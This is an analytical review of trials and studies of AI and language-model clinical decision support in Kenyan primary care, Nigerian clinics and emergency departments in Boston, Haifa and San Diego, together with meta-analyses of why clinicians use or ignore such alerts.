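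In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a typical success. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### The study of 40,000 visits

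From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently. Korom and colleagues call this a quality-improvement study, but random assignment makes it stronger than a before-and-after comparison.

A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The next table covers the main period, which began on March 1. Its error rates are approximate and were calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

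| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The gains are worthwhile, but the doctors still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. They agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). This low agreement may hide part of a real benefit, as in the Swiss trial. OpenAI, which has an interest in a good result, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

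The median visit also lasted longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Most of the difference came from visits in which the tool gave many responses.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere is a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received an unsuitable drug were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3%).

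Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two reports concerned deaths, and GPT-4o had generated red alerts in both cases. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. Red alerts did not always display properly in the first weeks of the study, when the infant was seen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

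### What coaching changed

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first, in February, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts had made almost no difference. Managers checked a sample of the alerts and judged them generally good.

Starting in March, Penda coached its staff. A respected colleague at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and managers discussed cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician received their left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues. Penda also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the drugs.

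The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, and the reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6% to 16%.

Coaching is a likely reason for the improvement, but the study cannot isolate its effect because Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts ended the study doing worse than they had midway through the coaching.

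Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Some of this drop may come from clinicians learning to write notes that satisfy the model. Ratings of the visits by two other OpenAI models showed a 19% to 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in doctors' ratings, and Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have adapted their notes to a language model's preferences.

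### Better notes or better care

A reviewer who sees only the notes cannot easily tell better treatment from better note-taking. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*) tested this directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A doctor then independently examined the patient, treated them, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

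The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and liked the advice. Academic doctors working from the written notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Judged against laboratory tests, the advice did not significantly increase the number of cases of malaria, anaemia and urinary infection that the health workers would have detected. The model's recommendations on tests and drugs were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's own decisions as towards them.

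The Nigerian result means that better ratings of notes are weak evidence of better care. It does not show that the Kenyan gains were limited to the notes, because the Nigerian health workers had less clinical training than Penda's officers and their tool was a prototype.

### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, researchers began a trial with patient outcomes as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same records system without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

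The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided which events counted as treatment failure.

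| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure with the tool was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08). This corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

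### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw figures show slightly more failures with the tool, while the adjusted figure suggests fewer. Both can be correct if clinics differ in how often treatment fails and the two groups of patients are spread unevenly among them. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
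| Clinic B, healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients who had the tool do better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of them came from the clinic where failure is common. An adjusted analysis corrects this by comparing patients within the same clinic and then combining the comparisons.

The trial's groups were very uneven at some clinics. At Zimmerman, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware. The first study divided the staff within each clinic, which prevents most of this imbalance, but the trial apparently randomised officers across the whole network.

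The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, although it depends on how well the statistical model captured the differences between clinics. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 16 clinics had fewer than 200 failures between them and the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

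### Better notes, unchanged prescribing

The family doctors on the panel also rated the notes of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for completeness. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The specific decisions that the trial tracked did not improve. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, while 42% were treated correctly with it and 46% without it. Officers with the tool did not diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often, and they referred about as many malnourished children to a nutritionist as officers without it. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician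 decisions in real-world primary care trial*, credits the tool with better decisions, but this is based on the ratings of notes, the kind of evidence that the Nigerian study casts doubt on.

GPT-4o cost about four US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool (interval 4 to 25 cents), perhaps because officers chose cheaper ones. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results. If the saving is real, it more than covers the cost of the model, but not necessarily the cost of building and maintaining the software and training staff. Visits were not noticeably longer with the tool this time, and the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

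### Sound alerts and incomplete responses

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in 42.4%, about 92% in total. It rated 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if every outright refusal was unjustified, refusals would account for only 232 of the 716 unjustified responses, so most of the others must have come from officers who followed only part of the advice. By contrast, most overrides of drug-interaction warnings at Leuven were harmless.

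But the panel could judge only from the record, and an officer may know that a patient cannot afford a test or will refuse an injection. The tool also made mistakes. One officer in the first study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after the officer had noted that the patient was vomiting everything. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

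Nobody coached the officers during the trial or rewarded them for using the tool. Agweyu and colleagues reasonably wanted to measure its effect in ordinary conditions, but in the first study the tool had done little to improve treatment in the month before coaching began. The trial may therefore have underestimated what the tool can do with active management. Even with coaching, patients' health might not have improved, because the first study found no clear difference there either.

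### How many patients a trial would need

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, as they had assumed, although they later wrote that failures had been rarer than expected. The difficulty was that they had planned for such a large effect.

An effect smaller than a halving of treatment failures fits the earlier evidence better. In the first study, the tool prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits. The trial's adjusted estimate is half a treatment failure prevented per 100 patients, which would mean that one in 14 corrected errors spared a patient a failure. Halving the failure rate would have required one in seven. The lower ratio is believable because many patients in primary care have minor infections and recover whatever the clinician does.

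If the true benefit is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to detect it reliably, assuming that patients seen by the same officer are as similar as the researchers expected. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest fall in rarer events, such as hospitalisation or death, would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

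This problem affects any advice tool that covers every complaint. A trial of a kidney injury alert can enrol only patients with kidney injury, many of whom will do badly. A general tool helps a few patients with each of many conditions, and a trial that enrols all patients has to count everyone else too. Researchers could instead enrol only patients at higher risk. If 18% of them had a bad outcome, as in the Swiss trial, detecting the same relative effect would take about an eighth as many patients. However, the trial would not measure the effect on the clinic's other patients.

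### Who the results apply to

Penda is a private urban network with regular audits, peer review and a good records system. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda therefore had little room to improve, and that the tool might help more in weaker clinics. That is possible, but raters in the first study found a treatment error in more than half of Penda's visits without the tool, so Penda still had much to improve. Weaker clinics may also lack the tests, drugs and reliable records that officers need to act on the advice.

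Officers in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial, because the click version had been available at all 16 clinics in 2024. If so, the difference between the groups would be smaller than the tool's full effect.

GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. Penda chose it partly for its speed, because advice that arrives late is hard to use. A stronger model might catch problems that AI Consult missed. For example, one safety report in the first study involved a patient in early pregnancy who was prescribed a drug that is unsafe at that stage. A stronger model would help less with the red alerts, because most were already sound and clinicians only partly followed them.

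The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency stabilisation or referral, and those whose mental state prevented them from consenting. Only 1.5% of the patients analysed were over 55. The trial's reassuring safety results therefore do not extend to the sickest patients in an emergency department, who could be harmed more by a wrong suggestion or a minute spent reading a pop-up.

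## Language-model advice in emergency departments

Emergency departments have to treat the very sick patients whom the Kenyan trial excluded. A 2024 language model identified the right diagnosis from an American emergency department's written records more often than two experienced physicians did. There is less evidence from live emergency care, and it is less encouraging. Doctors at a hospital in Haifa opened a language-model advice tool less and less over four weeks, and patients' stays were no shorter. A model in San Diego that reviewed sepsis care after the visit raised compliance with a national standard, but most of the gain came from a part of the standard that depends on what doctors write down.

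### Diagnosing from written records

On December 5, 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested it on 79 randomly chosen patients admitted from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to general medicine or medical intensive care. They gave o1 the text of each patient's record as it stood at three moments, including triage, when it contained little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, the nurse's note and a provisional diagnosis.

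The model and two internists (specialists in adult medicine) read the same text, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The researchers converted all the lists to one format. Two other physicians, who had established the final diagnoses from the complete records, graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess who had written each list, they answered "can't tell" for about 84% of them. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

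| Moment | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better internist fell from 11 percentage points at triage, when the record contained the least information, to 4 on admission. The later texts also included the emergency doctor's reasoning, so part of the accuracy at those stages, for both the model and the internists, was due to the doctor who examined the patient.

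*Science* published a revised version in April 2026, with 76 patients. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that o1 was right at triage in 67.1% of cases, and the two internists in 55.3% and 50.0%. That is 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the internists. Chance could account for some of o1's nine-patient lead over the better internist, but models released since o1 are stronger, so the result may well understate what a current one could do.

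The choice of patients limits the result more than the age of the model does. The study included only admitted patients, so it did not cover those sent home, for whom a missed diagnosis is especially dangerous because nobody is watching them. The internists were not emergency physicians, and they worked from text alone, without seeing or questioning the patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the task second-opinion diagnosis rather than real-time decision-making. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and whether to admit, not the exact diagnosis.

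A list of possible diagnoses can also include the right disease but be a poor guide if it omits a dangerous alternative. On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at triage. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4 (2023), senior physicians or residents. In a 2026 study, Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that models named final diagnoses well but did badly at the early stage, when a doctor has to list the possible diagnoses. This does not contradict the o1 result if the models tended to include the true disease but leave out others that a doctor should consider.

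Other comparisons used cases too easy to show whether models diagnose better than physicians. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, the physicians diagnosed 92% of emergency cases correctly, GPT-4 97%, and GPT-4o (2024) and a smaller model 99%. The study found no clear evidence that the models were better. With all scores above 90%, the test cases probably left out the patients for whom a doctor would want a second opinion.

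### What doctors gain from an accurate model

Doctors who consult an accurate model are not necessarily as accurate as the model. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with results from earlier studies in which physicians worked on written cases with or without GPT-4.

| Median score | Six diagnostic cases | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
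| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Physicians with their usual resources | 74% | 34% |

On the diagnostic cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone and only 2 points above physicians without it. They evidently made little use of the model, either because they disregarded its answers or because they did not ask it the right questions. On the management cases, which tested decisions about what to do next, physicians with GPT-4 scored almost the same as the model alone. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggested to the Science Media Centre that doctors may unconsciously defer to the AI's answer, which would be automation bias. The diagnostic cases suggest the opposite problem, that doctors rely on the model too little, and 11 written cases are too few to show which is more common.

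### Extra tests and admissions

Older language models recommended admission and tests too often. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and Kornblith, 2024), a study from the University of California, San Francisco, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, both from 2023, on emergency decisions such as whether to admit a patient. The models did worse than resident physicians on every task except antibiotic prescribing. According to HCPLive (2024), they had high sensitivity but low specificity, so they often recommended care that patients did not need.

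Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 emergency patients, 250 of whom need admission, and uses a model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The model would recommend admission for about 238 of the 250, but also for 300 of the other 750. If the hospital followed these recommendations, more than half of the patients it admitted could have gone home.

Newer models are much better at diagnosis but still seem to recommend too many tests. Peter Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary testing that could do more harm than good. In one case from his own study, o1-preview proposed seven groups of laboratory tests, four kinds of scan, genetic panels and possibly a bone biopsy for a patient with low blood phosphate. Physicians judged 87.5% of the model's test plans correct, but their grading scale did not separately penalise unnecessary tests. Such a long list may be acceptable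 for a rare disease in a teaching hospital, but a crowded emergency department cannot work through one for each patient.

More recently, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reported that the tests and referrals language models recommended across 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Higher cost doesn't prove waste, since some of the extra tests might have found disease. These studies also measured what the models recommended, not what doctors would have ordered after reading the advice. In the Swiss trial, Isabel's long lists of diagnoses did not lead doctors to order noticeably more tests.

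### Shaked in Haifa

Few studies have tested language models during live emergency visits. One early study, *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients*, enrolled 32 adults between January and April 2024. That is enough to test whether such a study is feasible, but too few to show whether the model or the physicians are better. A larger test took place at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, whose neurology director, Shahar Shelly, developed a system called Shaked.

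Shaked combines several language models. According to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), it reads a patient's history and laboratory results, compares the case with similar ones, and suggests diagnoses and treatments. It also advises whether a patient needs a scan and how urgently, warns about patients likely to deteriorate, and answers typed questions about the record. Doctors review every recommendation and make the final decision.

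The hospital's examples suggest that the software may be most useful for searching old records. A young woman arrived with sudden paralysis on one side of her face, and the department was preparing for a stroke. Shaked flagged that she had undergone complex dental work two weeks earlier, and a specialist then diagnosed acute gum inflammation. When a four-month-old girl came in with a broken thigh, the software found a visit for a different injury a month earlier, which raised suspicion of abuse.

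In both cases the decisive fact was already in the record, where a busy doctor might not have looked. But the hospital chose these examples and did not report how often Shaked raises false suspicions. Idit Pasternak, who directs the children's emergency department, also said that without the software the team would still have consulted a specialist and discussed the infant's case.

### The four-week trial

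*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial of Shaked published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. For four weeks, doctors in one emergency unit could use Shaked while a parallel unit worked as usual. The two units treated 1,138 patients. The trial followed DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early tests of AI decision support with real patients. Such tests check whether a system is safe and whether staff use it, and are usually too small to show whether patients do better. Yesil does not name the language models or give their release dates.

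Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Advice can also be appropriate without telling the doctor anything new, such as advice to take blood from a patient with chest pain.

The researchers found no adverse events, but the trial could have missed an uncommon harm. If half the patients were in the unit with Shaked and doctors opened it for half of those, they used it for about 285 people. A harm affecting one patient in 200 would then have had about a one in four chance of not occurring during the trial.

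The average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less with Shaked, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.077). The trial included only two units, so other differences between them, such as staffing or the mix of patients, could also have affected the results.

### Why doctors stopped opening it

Doctors' use of Shaked fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, because the odds that a doctor opened the software fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor with a 70% chance of using Shaked at the start of a shift would have a 39% chance after four hours and 14% after eight.

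However, unless shifts became longer or busier during the trial, fatigue within a shift cannot explain why use declined over four weeks, because doctors start each shift afresh. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned that the advice seldom changed what they did. Even the fall within a shift may be due to workload rather than fatigue, since later in a shift doctors have more patients to look after at once and more cases to hand over.

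The remedy depends on why doctors did not use Shaked more. If they were too busy to open it, the hospital could show its advice automatically, as Penda's clinics in Kenya did after clinicians neglected the button. If they had found the advice unhelpful, automatic display would only add interruptions. The odds of doctors using Shaked were about three times as high for radiology consultations (interval 1.58 to 5.63), so they seem to have found it worth opening for some decisions.

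### The claim of an hour saved

In July 2026, after Shaked had been in use for six months, its developers announced that it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The account from Technion UK includes no patient numbers, no comparison group and no description of how the hospital measured these changes. Shelly also said that Shaked had spared patients unnecessary CT scans, but gave no figures.

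The trial does not support either time saving. Its result for consultations implies an interval from about 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer, which excludes a 25-minute saving. The one-hour saving is harder to check because it concerns admitted patients, and the trial reported length of stay for all patients. If a third of patients were admitted and each left for a ward an hour sooner, the average stay would fall by 20 minutes, which a trial of this size could miss. But if the benefit came only through doctors opening the program, and they opened it for 30% of admitted patients, those patients' stays would have to be more than three hours shorter on average to reduce the average for all admitted patients by one hour.

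The software may have improved since the trial, and some of its functions, such as ranking the queue for scans, don't depend on a doctor opening it. The trial also lasted only four weeks, while the announcement covers six months. These differences could explain why the two accounts conflict, but only a published comparison with enough patients could show that they do. Rambam has registered a study of a language-model system in its emergency department, apparently Shaked or a predecessor. According to Syfrah, the study will assess how accurately doctors diagnose patients when they use the system and how useful they find it.

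In *Humans Make More Mistakes* (Shahaf, 2026), a Hebrew article that the news site ynet published in partnership with the hospital, Shelly warns that constant help from such systems can weaken doctors' ability to decide for themselves. He compares it to relying on a navigation app. He proposes building the software so that the doctor must complete one step of the reasoning.

This might protect doctors' skills, but it conflicts with the evidence from his own trial. A program that requires more thought is likely to be used even less in the seventh hour of a shift. Nobody has yet measured whether Shaked weakens doctors' judgement, and its low use, at 30%, was the more immediate problem.

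### Feedback on sepsis care in San Diego

A trial at the University of California, San Diego, avoided this problem because doctors did not have to consult the software. A language model read the records of patients with sepsis and checked whether their care met SEP-1, the federal measure of whether patients with severe sepsis receive the recommended tests and treatments in time. The software takes seconds to check a case. Human reviewers need 63 steps, and hospitals usually send doctors the results months later, as Syfrah notes.

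According to the university's announcement, *Study: Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care*, the software notified the department's clinical leaders, who evaluated the result and passed it on to the treating doctors, with recommendations where care had fallen short. The announcement describes the models as small and designed to protect patients' privacy, but does not name them.

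In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) randomised 66 senior emergency physicians to this feedback or the usual process. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the physicians treated 301 patients to whom the measure applied. The software's assessment matched expert review in 92% of cases.

| | Usual process (121 patients) | Rapid feedback (180 patients) |
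|---|---|---|
| Care met the whole measure | 70.1% | 82.9% |
| Fluid component not met | 13.2% | 1.7% |
| Care fell short for other reasons only | 16.7% | 15.4% |

After adjustment for differences between physicians, compliance was 13.0 percentage points higher with feedback (interval 2.5 to 23.4). The gain came mainly from more patients receiving care that met the fluid component. Patients whose care met that component but fell short elsewhere were almost as common with feedback as without it (last row, calculated from the other two).

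The fluid component requires 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, or just over two litres for a 70 kg patient. Compliance depends heavily on documentation, because a doctor who deliberately gives less, for example to someone with a weak heart, can still comply by recording the reason. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better notes, which have some value but would not make a patient more likely to survive.

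Another doubt is that the groups were uneven: physicians who received feedback treated 180 eligible patients, while the others treated 121. Differences in how many shifts they worked may explain some of this gap. But the physicians knew which group they were in, and a reviewer quoted with the abstract suggested that this could have influenced which patients they selected. If feedback also made physicians quicker to record severe sepsis, their group could have included milder cases, as can happen with sepsis alerts.

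Admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, though the trial was far too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. It is also uncertain whether meeting SEP-1 saves lives. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports that patients whose care did not comply tended to be older, with more illnesses and more complicated symptoms. After adjustment for these differences, compliance was no longer associated with lower mortality.

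Three of the San Diego researchers, including Aaron Boussina, co-founded and hold shares in Clairyon, a company that develops digital health products. An award to the company funded part of the study.

### Feedback afterwards and advice during the visit

Unlike advice during a visit, the feedback in the San Diego trial came too late to change the patient's emergency care and could only improve the doctor's treatment of later patients. If the 66 physicians were split evenly, each one in the feedback group treated about five or six of the trial's patients in seven months, and the first of those patients could not benefit. The method is more like the coaching at Penda, where managers showed clinicians their own record, than like a pop-up.

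Because of the delay, doctors don't have to stop work to read the message, and someone can check it first. That check matters because the software and the experts disagree about 8% of cases. An error in later feedback may annoy doctors or teach them something wrong, but the same error during a visit could lead to needless antibiotics or two litres of fluid for a patient who cannot tolerate it.

Alerts can also raise compliance during the visit. In the randomised trial *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, software monitored patients with suspected sepsis and paged clinicians when treatment was at risk of missing the three-hour deadline. Clinicians then ordered and delivered more of the recommended care. This trial, too, was underpowered to detect an effect on deaths. Many of the patients had negative cultures and soon stopped antibiotics, so the alerts probably sped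 up treatment for some people without sepsis.

The San Diego team added a language model to COMPOSER to try to reduce such errors, but *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* does not compare randomised groups.

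## What the cases share, and how AI support can be introduced in emergency departments

Advice fails to help a patient if it is wrong, late or unseen, if the clinician rejects it or already knows it, or if it leads to no useful action. The table shows where each system in the earlier sections seems to have failed.

| System | Where it broke | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Unseen | It never reached a hospital ward |
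| Leeds abdominal pain program | Unseen, sometimes wrong | Doctors often left it unused, and it was less accurate outside Leeds |
| Order entry in Pittsburgh | Late | The new procedures probably delayed urgent drugs |
| Drug-interaction warnings | Wrong, then rejected | Most did not apply to the patient |
| Head-injury rule in American departments | Already known | Doctors already avoided most needless scans |
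| X-ray guidance in Singapore | Unseen, already known | Half the doctors did not adopt it |
| Kidney injury alerts | No useful action | Doctors did slightly more, and patients did no better |
| Sepsis alerts | Wrong, late or already known | Many came after treatment had begun |
| TriageGO | No clear break | Nurses improved, but nobody showed that patients did |
| Isabel in Switzerland | Already known | Most first diagnoses were right without it |
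| AI Consult in Kenya | Rejected in part | Officers followed most red alerts only partly |
| Shaked in Haifa | Unseen | Doctors opened it less each week |

Inaccuracy was the main problem only for the interaction warnings and the early sepsis models. Most of the other systems gave sound advice that clinicians did not see, did not follow or did not need, so greater accuracy would have prevented only a minority of these failures.

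A hospital that gets its doctors to use a decision support system more should expect to meet another obstacle, because solving one problem often reveals the next. The Swiss residents used Isabel for almost every patient, but their diagnoses hardly changed. Individual advice on kidney injury got doctors to do more, but patients did no better.

### How often clinicians use the support on offer

Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 controlled studies of systems that clinicians were free to ignore. Clinicians used the support on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have (interval 23.2% to 47.1%). In studies that counted clinicians, 65.6% used the system at least once. In studies that counted single events, such as alerts, clinicians used the support for 26.1% of events. Uptake did not differ significantly between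 emergency departments and other settings, though only six of the studies took place in an emergency department.

True uptake is probably lower, because only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported it, and researchers have more reason to publish a high figure than a low one.

Of 52 features of the systems and their introduction, two had a statistically significant link to higher uptake. One was a formal check that the patient data the software needed were available and accurate, and the other was a plan for dealing with further obstacles to the recommended care, such as the cost of a drug. The reminder to vaccinate patients without a spleen relied on an entry missing from most of their records, a problem that a data check could have found.

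Systems with the data check had odds of use about 3.4 times as high, and those with a plan for other obstacles had odds about 5.2 times as high. If clinicians would otherwise use a system 30% of the time, those ratios imply use about 59% and 69% of the time, respectively. Both intervals are wide and start just above no effect, and only seven of the 58 systems in the analysis had dealt with other obstacles. Kouri and colleagues regard the result as a hypothesis, but it fits the Singapore study, where a website could not remove doctors' fear of lawsuits.

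### Where advice should appear

Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, looked for the features of successful systems in 70 randomised trials. Four stood out: the system gave advice automatically as part of normal work, recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient, gave the advice when and where the clinician was deciding, and used a computer to produce it. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice, compared with about 18 of the other 38 (calculated by subtraction).

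*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013), which covers 162 trials, seems to contradict this. Systems that showed their advice inside the electronic chart or ordering screen were less likely to succeed (odds ratio 0.37, interval 0.17 to 0.80), although that is the obvious way to fit advice into normal work. One possible explanation is that the later review includes more hospitals whose screens were already full of alerts, so an automatic prompt might have stood out less in 2010 than in 1995.

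Both reviews also sorted trials into successes and failures, so a large trial can count as a success for a tiny improvement while a small trial of a better system counts as a failure. When Kwan and colleagues analysed the size of the improvement instead, none of the software features they tested was reliably linked to a larger one. Neither list is therefore a reliable guide to designing an effective system.

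The 2013 review found much better odds of success for systems that required a reason for overriding advice (odds ratio 11.23, confidence interval 1.98 to 63.72). The interval is so wide that the size of the effect is almost unknown, and doctors in Birmingham picked a meaningless reason from the menu. Requiring a reason may work for rare alerts, but doctors may start answering without thought when an alert is common.

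Evaluations by a system's own developers were more likely to report success (odds ratio 4.35). This matters when reading the evidence for new products, because the main studies of TREWS, COMPOSER and TriageGO all involved people who had developed the system.

### Early and late in an emergency visit

*The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making* (Born, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reviews 83 emergency department studies. The researchers asked whether the information came before or after the doctor had a working diagnosis, and whether it appeared automatically or the doctor had to look it up. The table gives the number of measures on which the software had the desired effect.

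| | Before a working diagnosis | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that appear unasked | 6 of 20 | 35 of 40 |
| Information that doctors look up | 8 of 9 | 1 of 5 |

Born and colleagues attribute the pattern to information overload. A doctor who has just met a patient already has a lot to take in, and an alert adds more. The early alerts that worked tended to prompt a single action, such as a lactate test, a blood culture or a report to child services. Once the doctor has a diagnosis and orders a drug or scan, there is less to take in, and a warning about that order is easier to use. Doctors seldom look anything up at that stage because they don't feel they lack information.

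The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the studies measured different outcomes for early and late alerts. Nine of the 20 early results concerned deaths, length of stay or admissions, and none of the nine was favourable. The other 11 measured what doctors did, and six of those were favourable. The late alerts mostly concerned orders for scans and drugs, which are easier to change. Born and colleagues also gave every study equal weight regardless of its quality, and the results for looking things up come from very few studies.

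Still, the pattern suggests checking orders automatically and limiting early alerts to one clear step. Tools that made a patient's records easier to find or read did well at any stage (22 of 25 measures), which fits Shaked's most convincing examples in Haifa.

Making a tool easy to use does not ensure that physicians will use it. *Usability of a human factors-based clinical decision support in the emergency department* describes software to help diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Its designers used methods from human factors research, which fits technology to the people who use it. Emergency physicians rated the tool highly usable but seldom used it with patients, partly because it did not fit into their workflow.

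Decision support may also be more useful to triage nurses and junior doctors than to senior doctors. In Li, Scowen and colleagues (2026), *Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering*, staff at an Australian hospital saw a prototype that showed how often other departments ordered each blood test for similar patients. Triage nurses and junior doctors expected to use it when ordering. Senior doctors thought it would be less useful to them at that point but could help them review the department's habits. These are opinions about a demonstration rather than records of use, but they match what English staff told Honeyford's team about sepsis alerts.

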